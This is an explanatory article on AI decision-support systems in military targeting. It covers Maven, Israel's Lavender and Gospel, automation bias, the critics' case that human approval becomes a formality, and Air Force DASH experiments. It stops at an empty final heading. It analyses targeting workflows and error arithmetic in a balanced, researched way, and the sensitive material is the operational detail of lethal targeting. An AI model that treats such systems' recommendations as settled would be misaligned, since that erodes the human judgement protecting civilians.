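# How AI advice affects human decisions in war, and whether its users need special treatment

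## What AI decision-support systems do and how people can misuse their advice

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and recommend targets, assessments or actions to a person, who then decides. Armed forces use these systems for supply, planning, intelligence and choosing what to attack, and the United States, Israel and Ukraine have all used them in recent wars. Soldiers, lawyers and researchers disagree about how the advice affects its users' judgement, and about whether those users need training, time, testing and protection that users of a radio or a howitzer do not.

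### One target, six steps

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. Each country's doctrine divides it a little differently. The US joint doctrine on targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists six steps for the stage when forces carry out attacks: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps mostly confirm earlier decisions if staff planned the target days ahead, but staff have to do the work quickly and from scratch when a target turns up without warning.

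Suppose a military unit has surveillance drone footage of a truck under some trees, and the truck may be a mobile missile launcher. The unit uses Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI decision-support system.

In the find step, a computer-vision model (a program trained to recognise objects in images) scans the video and labels the truck. The possible target then appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The user is an analyst, someone who turns raw information into intelligence that others use to make decisions. The analyst must judge whether the box shows a launcher, a fuel tanker or something that can't be identified from the video. Depending on the answer, the unit pursues the truck at once, passes it to slower planning, keeps looking, or drops it and perhaps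 adds it to the no-strike list.

To fix the target, the unit turns more sensors on the truck. The unit needs a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay exposed. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The analyst has to decide whether the intercepted signal and the truck in the picture belong together.

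Tracking starts once the unit has a firm location and lasts until it knows the effect of the strike. If the sensors lose the truck, the unit must fix it again and may have to find it again. The software shows a live picture, and a language model can search thousands of earlier detections for patterns over time. During tracking, the analyst works with an operator, the person who uses the system directly and passes on, accepts or rejects its output. The two must decide whether the truck that comes out of a tunnel is the one that went in, and whether following it justifies using a drone that another unit wants.

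The decision to attack falls in the fourth step, which the doctrine calls "target". Staff check that attacking the truck would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that no other restriction protects it. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers for the strike, which the operator can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians. All this goes to the commander, the officer with legal authority to order or approve the attack. The commander must apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military gain. The estimate of harm informs this judgement, but under *JP 3-60* nobody may make it "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

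Once the commander approves, the unit engages. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how Maven sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery. The firing unit does not receive the video that started the process. The doctrine requires the force to keep checking what it is attacking before and during the engagement, since a bus may have parked beside the truck in the meantime, and someone must be ready to call off the attack. In the last step, analysts use images of the result to judge whether the weapon hit, how much damage it did and whether to recommend a second strike. Maven stores their damage reports.

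Several people thus use the same screen in turn. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces the workflow from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to firing units, and back to the analysts who examine the damage. Each person starts from what the previous one passed on, so a commander who studies the weapons ranking carefully can still approve a strike on a fuel tanker because of a mistake made three steps earlier. Some steps can also be combined. When an armed drone detects a target it can hit, the doctrine allows the unit to find and fix the target almost at once, with a much shorter approval process.

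### The systems in use

Militaries used computers to advise soldiers long before the current wave of AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same answer. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and users often cannot follow how the input led to the output. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the output of decision-support systems into descriptions of what is there, predictions of what will happen, and recommendations about what to do. Only recommendations look like advice, but a description can influence a decision just as strongly, because an analyst rarely asks about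 a truck that the software did not mark.

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage that it had too few analysts to watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. Maven now combines sensor feeds, target lists, language models and strike orders in one interface. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Probasco found that, in exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison covers staffing and efficiency but does not include a rate of wrong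 targets.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. That status brings its own budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. The policy analyst Virginia Burger called it "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders). Emelia Probasco, who has studied Maven for years, told DefenseScoop that Maven's users had lacked formal training because the system was not yet a programme of record. She said the armed services needed that status as a signal before they would take on training and maintenance. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official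 who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the campaign against Iran had raised demand.

Israel has used two AI decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes them as tools that recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other sites, while Lavender recommends people. Accounts conflict on how closely Israeli officers reviewed Lavender's output.

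Like Maven, Ukraine's Delta gives its users both information and advice. It combines data from sensors across the battlefield, lets soldiers query the data, and offers recommendations that algorithms derive from it.

None of these systems is an autonomous weapon, which, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun note that autonomous weapons act only when forces carry out an attack, while decision-support systems also help to prepare the target lists beforehand. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tanker for a launcher may fire, whereas the same mistake by Maven has no effect until a person acts on it. Maven therefore has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve before the system's output leads to action.

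The line between advice and a strike is less firm in practice than on paper. Maven already sends an approved order to the guns, so a person's approval is the main thing that separates the two. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven might in theory move from proposing targets for human review to being the platform forces use to do the targeting, and called that "a big deal". How much protection the approval gives depends on what the person does before approving.

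### Why the advice is sometimes wrong

A person in the loop is useful mainly because AI advice can be wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists several reasons for this. One is that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps saw a mild case with Maven when they noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. The developers then improved it. The problem was caught and fixed because the soldiers knew what normal performance looked like and had engineers at hand.

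Data about war is also scarce, and some of it is false because the enemy tries to deceive. Sensors cover some places better than others, so a system may find more targets where there are more cameras. Predictions about people are weaker than predictions about objects such as shells, whose paths follow physical laws. Nobody has an accurate model of what an enemy commander will do next, and more computing power does not remove that uncertainty. Language models can also produce wrong information in confident language, with made-up reasons, which may make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

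### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when the analyst confirms that the truck in the yellow box is a launcher and it turns out to be a tanker. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the software might not mark a real launcher at the edge of the same video, and the analyst might move on, assuming that the software would have marked any launcher.

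Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of machine advice that is good enough to follow. Kahn and colleagues note that it can persist even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives. They give two reasons why automation bias gets more attention. AI errors often look plausible, so a user can follow one without noticing, and people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. The second reason may reflect how people assign blame more than how dangerous each error is. A strike on the wrong truck leaves wreckage and witnesses, whereas an analyst who dismisses a correct warning about a launcher may never learn how the launcher was later used.

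Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means trusting a system only as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants. A user can follow or reject a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | Correct acceptance: the unit strikes a valid target | Wrong acceptance: the unit strikes something it should not have (an error of commission) |
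| **The user rejects it** | Wrong rejection: a valid target escapes (algorithm aversion, if this is a habit) | Correct rejection: the user catches the machine's mistake |

Automation bias appears only as a pattern over many decisions, when people accept wrong advice more often than the system's record and the other available evidence can justify. Accepting wrong advice once does not prove it. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake by doing so, and may have had good reason to trust the system each time.

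In a hypothetical case, a system recommends 1,000 strikes, and 900 of the recommendations are right. One user accepts them all, making 100 wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections. A sceptical user checks each recommendation and catches half of the errors but also rejects a tenth of the good advice, making 50 wrong acceptances and 90 wrong rejections. The sceptical user makes more mistakes in total, 140 compared with 100, but approves half as many wrongful strikes.

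Which user a commander should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *a* be the harm from a wrong acceptance and *r* the harm from a wrong rejection. Accepting everything does 100*a* of harm, and the sceptic's method does 50*a* + 90*r*. The sceptic does better if 50*a* is greater than 90*r*, which means a wrongful strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed target. Few people would hesitate to choose the sceptic if the likely victims are a family in a car and the unit can find the missed truck again tomorrow, but the answer may change if the truck is about to fire on a city.

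The threshold also rises with the system's accuracy. If 990 of the 1,000 recommendations had been right, the same sceptic would have prevented 5 wrongful strikes and missed 99 valid targets. That is justified only if a wrongful strike is at least about 20 times as bad as a missed target.

A user who knows when the system tends to fail can do better than one who follows a fixed habit. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 recommendations came in bad weather, and these included 60 of the 100 errors. A user who applies the sceptic's checks only to those 200 and accepts the rest catches 30 errors and rejects 14 good recommendations. That leaves 70 wrong acceptances and 14 wrong rejections, and the total of 84 mistakes is lower than either of the other users' totals. A commander who considers a wrongful strike more than 3.8 times as bad as a missed target would still want the checks applied to every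 recommendation, if there is time. But someone has to know how accurate the system is in bad weather to make this choice.

In the arithmetic, every recommendation is advice to strike, so doubting one always means holding fire. But advice can also be a reason not to strike, and wrongly rejecting it then leads to a wrongful strike. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

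## The view that AI advice reduces human approval to a formality

Many of the lawyers and political scientists who study AI decision-support systems think that human approval protects civilians much less than governments suggest. They accept that a person makes the final decision, but argue that the software and the people who set it up have largely determined that decision by then, and that the approver has neither the time nor the information to reconsider it. Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, hold versions of this view, as do the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, shares many of their worries but states them more cautiously.

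The law of war places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that lawyers tend to imagine this decision-maker as rational, unbiased and in control of the technology. If real users are none of these things, a rule that a person must approve each attack protects civilians less than it appears to.

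The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this gap to a "flawed presumption" that such software leaves human judgement intact because it only shapes the use of force. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, similarly criticise the wider legal debate for concentrating on autonomous weapons and treating decision support as harmless.

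### How the judgement moves away from the approver

The argument begins with what the approver sees. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike from the first sensor reading to the damage assessment. In one month, algorithms scanning satellite images of a town flag twelve sites with unusual activity, and the military lists them all as potential targets. At one site, unmarked trucks come and go from a disused community centre.

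By the time an analyst opens that file, the building is already on a target list, though no one has asked what it is for. The analyst can ask whether it is a weapons store. But if a charity has started handing out food there and no sensor has picked that up, nothing on the screen would prompt the analyst to consider it. The analyst also sees none of the sites that the algorithms passed over, so can't easily tell whether the trucks that the software treats as unusual are in fact normal for the town.

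The way the software presents the choice also affects the analyst's decision. If Maven showed the truck from the earlier example as a launcher with a score of 87 out of 100, third on a list of forty, the analyst would be deciding whether there was a reason to disagree with the score instead of working out what the object was. An analyst with no particular reason to disagree would let the score stand. Greipl notes that AI systems often steer people in this way without their noticing.

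Another problem is that a score estimates how closely a person or object resembles examples in the software's data, while the legal test is whether the person is a fighter, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Applying that test requires judging what the person is doing and why. Supporters of these systems sometimes reply that the software never decides anyone's legal status. Greipl accepts this but thinks it does little to resolve the problem, since the output still affects how the user sees the person.

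Her example is software that looks for threats in the way people walk. A civilian with a disability may move in a way the training data did not include, and the software may mark that person as a threat. A reviewer should catch the error but may find the same walk suspicious, which weakens the usual case for a second check. If a machine is wrong about one person in ten, and a reviewer misses one in ten of those errors for unrelated reasons, then only one person in a hundred is still wrongly marked after review. If the reviewer misses the errors for the same reasons the machine made them, the figure stays close to one in ten.

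The ICRC reached a related conclusion in a report on decision-support tools. It found uncertainties, assumptions and biases in the software, in the user and in the interaction between them, and judged that complex machine-learning systems make many of these problems worse. It also noted that developers hope better tools could help commanders comply with the law. The ICRC is therefore warning about how armed forces use the software, while leaving open that some uses may help civilians.

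The critics think that even a careful approver rarely has time to get around the framing by checking the recommendation against the evidence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that opaque systems hide how a recommendation came about, so the user may not know which evidence to check. Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes a more basic obstacle. Armed forces buy systems such as Maven largely because people cannot review the amount of data that modern sensors produce. An officer can look at a few items behind a recommendation, but the software has usually selected them.

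A commander cannot easily make the legal judgement of proportionality from an estimate of unknown origin. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that opacity and automation bias together wear down people's ability to apply the law at all.

Rejecting a recommendation also takes more work than accepting it. An analyst can accept with a click, but to reject may have to find other footage, ask another unit, write down a reason and perhaps defend it to a superior who can see the machine's score. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, adds that military personnel under time pressure tend to prefer acting to not acting. Viveros Álvarez argues that when enough recommendations arrive, human control can shrink to "merely pressing a button". The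 post appeared on the ICRC's blog, but its author is an outside lawyer and does not speak for the organisation.

The difference in effort between agreeing and challenging would matter even if nobody were biased towards machines. Suppose an analyst works a ten-hour shift, and agreeing with a recommendation takes one minute while challenging it properly takes 40. If there are 60 recommendations, the analyst can challenge at most 13, or about a fifth. If the software improves and produces 120, the analyst can challenge at most 12, or a tenth. The analyst is as sceptical as before but has to accept most of the extra recommendations without examining them.

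### Who has made the decision by then

If the approver adds so little, somebody else must have made the judgement. Bode argues that people and machines share agency, the capacity to understand a choice and make it. Engineers decide which past cases the software learns from, an intelligence officer decides which phones and cameras to monitor, and somebody sets the score above which a person appears on a list. Dorsey and Bo, who examined reported Israeli practice since October 2023, conclude that AI systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. They think this can "constrain or even exclude" meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

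Commanders relied on other people to review surveillance footage long before they had software, so dependence on earlier steps cannot be the whole objection. The critics worry more that nobody will make the legal judgement. The engineer treats the software's score as a lead for an analyst to investigate, the analyst passes it on as a finding, and the commander assumes that someone has already confirmed it. Each can reasonably explain their own part, but nobody has asked whether the person on the list is a lawful target.

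The critics disagree about whether the problem can be fixed at the moment of approval. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the Senate and House armed services committees for approvers to have enough time and information for "genuine judgment". Greipl thinks extra time may help but is unlikely to be enough, because the assumptions that produce the errors entered the system years earlier. A reviewer with ten minutes instead of one would still see the same twelve sites. On Greipl's reasoning, safeguards have to begin when an armed force decides which system to buy and continue through development, use and later evaluation.

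The strength of this argument depends on the kind of system. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) warns against judging military AI as one thing, and separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. The argument is strongest for nominations, because the output already has the form of a decision. It is weaker for a program that translates intercepted calls or sorts images, since an analyst still has to turn the result into a claim about a target. But an early error can affect later decisions, as it did in the fuel tanker example.

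### The hearing in Congress

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They spoke after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had raised questions about the Pentagon's targeting software. As the headline indicates, they were concerned that a system may produce targets faster than people can confirm that the targets are genuine.

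*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing notice from the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, lists the "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among the risks and names decision-support systems alongside autonomous weapons. The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In May, Feldstein (2026) had written that the scale of AI-enabled conflict in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians.

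No witness represented the Pentagon or a company that builds the software. The hearing is therefore better evidence of how widely human rights organisations and academics share the concern than of what happens in an American targeting cell. The commission also added two documents closely relevant to the argument to its record, a 2025 submission by the ICRC to the UN Secretary-General and the magazine article that first described how Israeli officers reviewed targets from Lavender.

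Defenders of human approval often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not report it as a real attack. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, uses the story to show the appeal of a human in the loop, then argues that the arrangement leaves many of the dangers in place. Petrov's circumstances suggest why. He had only one alarm to consider and his own reason to doubt it, since he expected a real attack to involve far more than the handful of missiles on his screen. An officer who has dozens of names to approve in a day, and knows only what the software supplies about them, is in a much worse position to catch a mistake.

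### Lavender in Gaza

The critics' main case comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Abraham had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They described Lavender as a program that rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely each was to belong to a militant group. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

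One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it, mainly to make sure the person was a man. He said he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. According to the sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. That figure came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army gave officers broad permission to rely on the lists.

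Each step of the critics' argument appears in this account. Lavender produced the names, its score marked them as likely militants, 20 seconds was too short to look at the evidence, and the officers had many more names waiting. At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could review 37,000 names in three working days (about 206 hours in total), but at half an hour per name they would need 231 working days.

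The check was also nearly useless against the errors that mattered most. Officers looked for women because Hamas's military wing has none, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A male civil defence worker, or a man who shared a name with a militant, would pass. This could happen even if the officer did not trust Lavender too much, because one who doubted every name but followed the procedure exactly would have approved nearly the same people.

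A 10% error rate among 37,000 marked people does not mean that Israel killed 3,700 civilians by mistake. People who were marked were not necessarily attacked, and the rate came from checking a sample for links to militant groups, which is a looser test than whether the law allowed an attack on them. The error rate also depended on the army's criteria for marking people. One of Abraham's sources said that the number of suspects kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader one brought in police and civil defence workers. A 10% rate from one sample may therefore have been too low for the lists that officers used later. The 20 seconds came from one officer's description of his own work, and no published records show how typical it was.

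### The Israeli reply and later reporting

The Israeli military rejected the account. In replies to +972 and to the Guardian, which reported the same interviews, it denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that lets analysts compare intelligence from different sources, not a list of people the army could attack. Under its directives, analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

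This disagreement is partly about what Lavender is and partly about how people used it. The reply about analysts describes what the directives required, while Abraham's sources described what officers did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. Both could be true, since an officer can record an independent examination after only glancing at a name. The two descriptions of the software are harder to reconcile, because a database that only brings files together does not produce a score for each person.

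A later article, Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* in the Washington Post in December 2024, supports the sources on that point. It also describes Lavender as software that gave people a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Much of the article rests on unnamed people too, so it has some of the same weaknesses as Abraham's account, but it does not depend on Abraham's interviews alone.

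The Post's reporting focused more on the rules for using the software. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction. The army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier told the Post that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division attacked people without confirming Lavender's prediction at all. The military told the newspaper that an officer had to approve every recommendation, and that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

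These details complicate the critics' case. The army used Lavender first under a stricter rule and then under a looser one, and the amount of checking changed with the rule. Commanders also chose the score at which a person became a suspect and how many civilian deaths they would accept in a strike on a suspect. This evidence suggests that approval became a formality in Gaza in good part because of a decision by senior officers, who could have decided otherwise with the same software.

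A narrower version of Dorsey and Bo's argument still holds. Without Lavender, the army could not have produced 37,000 names in a few weeks, and it would have had less reason to stop asking for a second source. When software supplies targets faster than staff can confirm them, commanders come under pressure to lower the standard of confirmation, especially after an attack like that of 7 October. Evidence from Gaza alone cannot establish whether commanders elsewhere would give way to the same pressure. Outsiders also cannot yet say how often a longer review would have changed the decision, because the Israeli military has not published its review times, its score thresholds or the number of recommendations its officers rejected.

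## The view that AI advice improves military judgement

Supporters of AI decision support, including Pentagon and Israeli military officials and some scholars, want to compare people who use the software with people who do the same work without it, who have made terrible mistakes. They think critics instead compare users with an ideal officer who has plenty of time and complete information. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender looks reckless by that standard, but no army has officers who meet it.

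On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomb killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, American forces followed a white Toyota around the city by drone for about eight hours. They expected another bombing and concluded that the driver was preparing it. They fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication, errors in carrying out the strike, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The drone video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, but the people watching didn't notice the child.

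Software could in principle have helped at several points. An image-recognition program is not affected by fatigue or a desire for revenge, and it could have marked the child in the video. A system that combined the video with a map of aid offices might have shown why the car stopped where it did. When staff had settled on one explanation and one response, a planning tool could have suggested other ways to deal with the car. If software had also done the routine data matching, staff would have had more time to work out who was in the car.

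All of that is hypothetical, but the Vincennes case shows that a frightened crew can make a mistake even when its machine is right. Commanders also credit AI with protecting their own people. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command said that one tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post gives an Israeli version of the argument. In its account, a modern headquarters receives data from hundreds of sources, each covering only part of the battlefield. AI filters and combines the data, ranks threats and proposes courses of action. The commander remains the only decision-maker and has more attention left for legal and political questions. The article doesn't measure these benefits, and the Israeli military has published no figures to support its own similar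 claims.

Kahn and colleagues give Israel's defenders some support on Lavender. They think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and they read Israel's use of the system as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under the rules of engagement. They rely on the Washington Post's article, which does not settle the dispute.

The Pentagon is counting on these benefits. Its AI Acceleration Strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, has seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding AI that does not yet behave quite as intended.

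### Speed, accuracy and civilian harm

Supporters often combine the claims that AI makes decisions faster, makes them more accurate and spares civilians, but each claim needs its own evidence. Speed is the time from receiving a problem to having a decision. Accuracy is the share of decisions that meet some standard, such as choosing a plan that would work or correctly judging whether a truck is a launcher. Civilian harm is the number of civilians killed and injured, and it depends on how many attacks a force carries out as well as how good each decision is.

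Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a day and 10 of the strikes are wrong. It then buys software that cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% and lets it strike 1,000 targets a day. Its decisions are now faster and more accurate, but it carries out 50 wrong strikes a day instead of 10. A tenfold increase in targets struck is realistic, because CSIS attributes an increase of that size to Maven on the first day of the war with Iran.

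A supporter could reply that a faster campaign may end the war sooner, or destroy launchers that would have killed civilians on the other side. Either could be true, but then the case for the software depends on how the whole war would have gone without it, which is much harder to establish than an error rate.

Accuracy can also rise without any benefit to civilians because the standard doesn't account for harm to them. If a system correctly identifies a militant commander's house, that counts as a success whether or not the commander's family is at home. Someone still has to estimate and weigh the harm to civilians.

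### The 18th Airborne Corps

The supporters' best-known evidence that AI speeds up decisions is that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the 2003 Iraq targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes Probasco as writing that the 2003 cell was "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". The corps developed Maven with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Without Maven, staff collect data, ask permission and match munitions to targets by hand, and they can make a mistake at each step. Kahn and colleagues say Maven cut the time the corps needed to target accurately by a factor of 100.

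A saving this large is hard to explain away, even if exercises are easier than war. Staff in an exercise can prepare for weeks, and no enemy attacks their sensors. But the comparison doesn't include a rate of wrong targets, so it is evidence of efficiency, not accuracy.

The time AI saves helps judgement only if staff use it to think longer about difficult decisions, as supporters assume they will. According to Probasco, the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. For a team of 20, that leaves 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. That may be plenty for small decisions, such as which gun should fire, and many tactical decisions are small. But a unit that pursues this goal is using most of the time it saves to make more decisions.

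### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested accuracy more directly in a series of events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each two-week event in Las Vegas, software companies build AI tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. After the first event, in 2025, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

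DASH 2 dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this without AI, then built tools to help them. In the final demonstrations, the Air Force compared crews using the tools with crews working without them. For DASH 3, it brought in American, Canadian and British operators and set broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship.

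| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Match weapons to targets | Plan a sequence of actions across air, sea, space and electronic warfare |
| **People without AI** | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of the plans were viable |
| **AI tools** | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans were viable |

The time savings are so large that the details of how they were measured hardly matter. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the DASH 2 task took about 10 minutes without AI. Even by that estimate, the tools would have been far faster.

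Accounts of accuracy in DASH 2 are less consistent. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described it as "on par with human performance". A few days later Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The two statements are compatible if the crews' own plans were also often flawed. Claude gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can stop the sensor from finding the target. A tired planner could easily miss that mistake if the rest of the plan was sound.

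Even when accuracy is equal, such a sharp rise in the number of plans creates extra work. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. According to the department's account, one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and one change to its algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. About 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid at 70%, and about 30 at 90%. No crew can check 300 plans, so a crew's choice would depend on how well the software ranked them. Claude thought people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future", though he expected the error rate to fall once developers had more than two weeks to work.

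The DASH 3 result looks like the improvement he predicted. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, gives the figures of 97% and 48% and quotes the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying his team saw no hallucinations, meaning outputs the AI had made up. The result is the best evidence so far that AI can produce better military plans than trained people.

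Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately given the crews problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered parts. A supporter could fairly answer that real wars also bring unfamiliar problems and too much to read. The 48% figure is therefore useful evidence about people in a crisis, but weak evidence about an experienced crew doing its usual job.

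The 97% is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not said how the other tools scored. Comparing the best of several tools with typical crews favours the tools. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as the situation changed.

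Weather is a bigger gap, because Claude's example from DASH 2 was about weather and the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include it. Staff instead introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't measure whether the best tool would have avoided sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

The 97% is a rating of the tool's plans, not of anyone's judgement. A crew given good plans may still pick the worst of them or spoil one by changing it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a foundation to build on. If crews generally use the plans this way, the software supplies options and people still do the last and hardest part. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

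In May 2026 the Air Force went further and linked three tools that sorted incoming information, matched it with available forces and proposed plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in DASH, said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Her claim is close to the supporters' argument about time, but the release does not report how much attention the tools saved or how operators used it.

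The published accounts of these experiments do not mention civilian harm as a measure. A plan could count as viable and tactically valid because the aircraft had enough fuel and the right weapon. Researchers have to look at real strikes to find out whether AI advice reduces civilian harm.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

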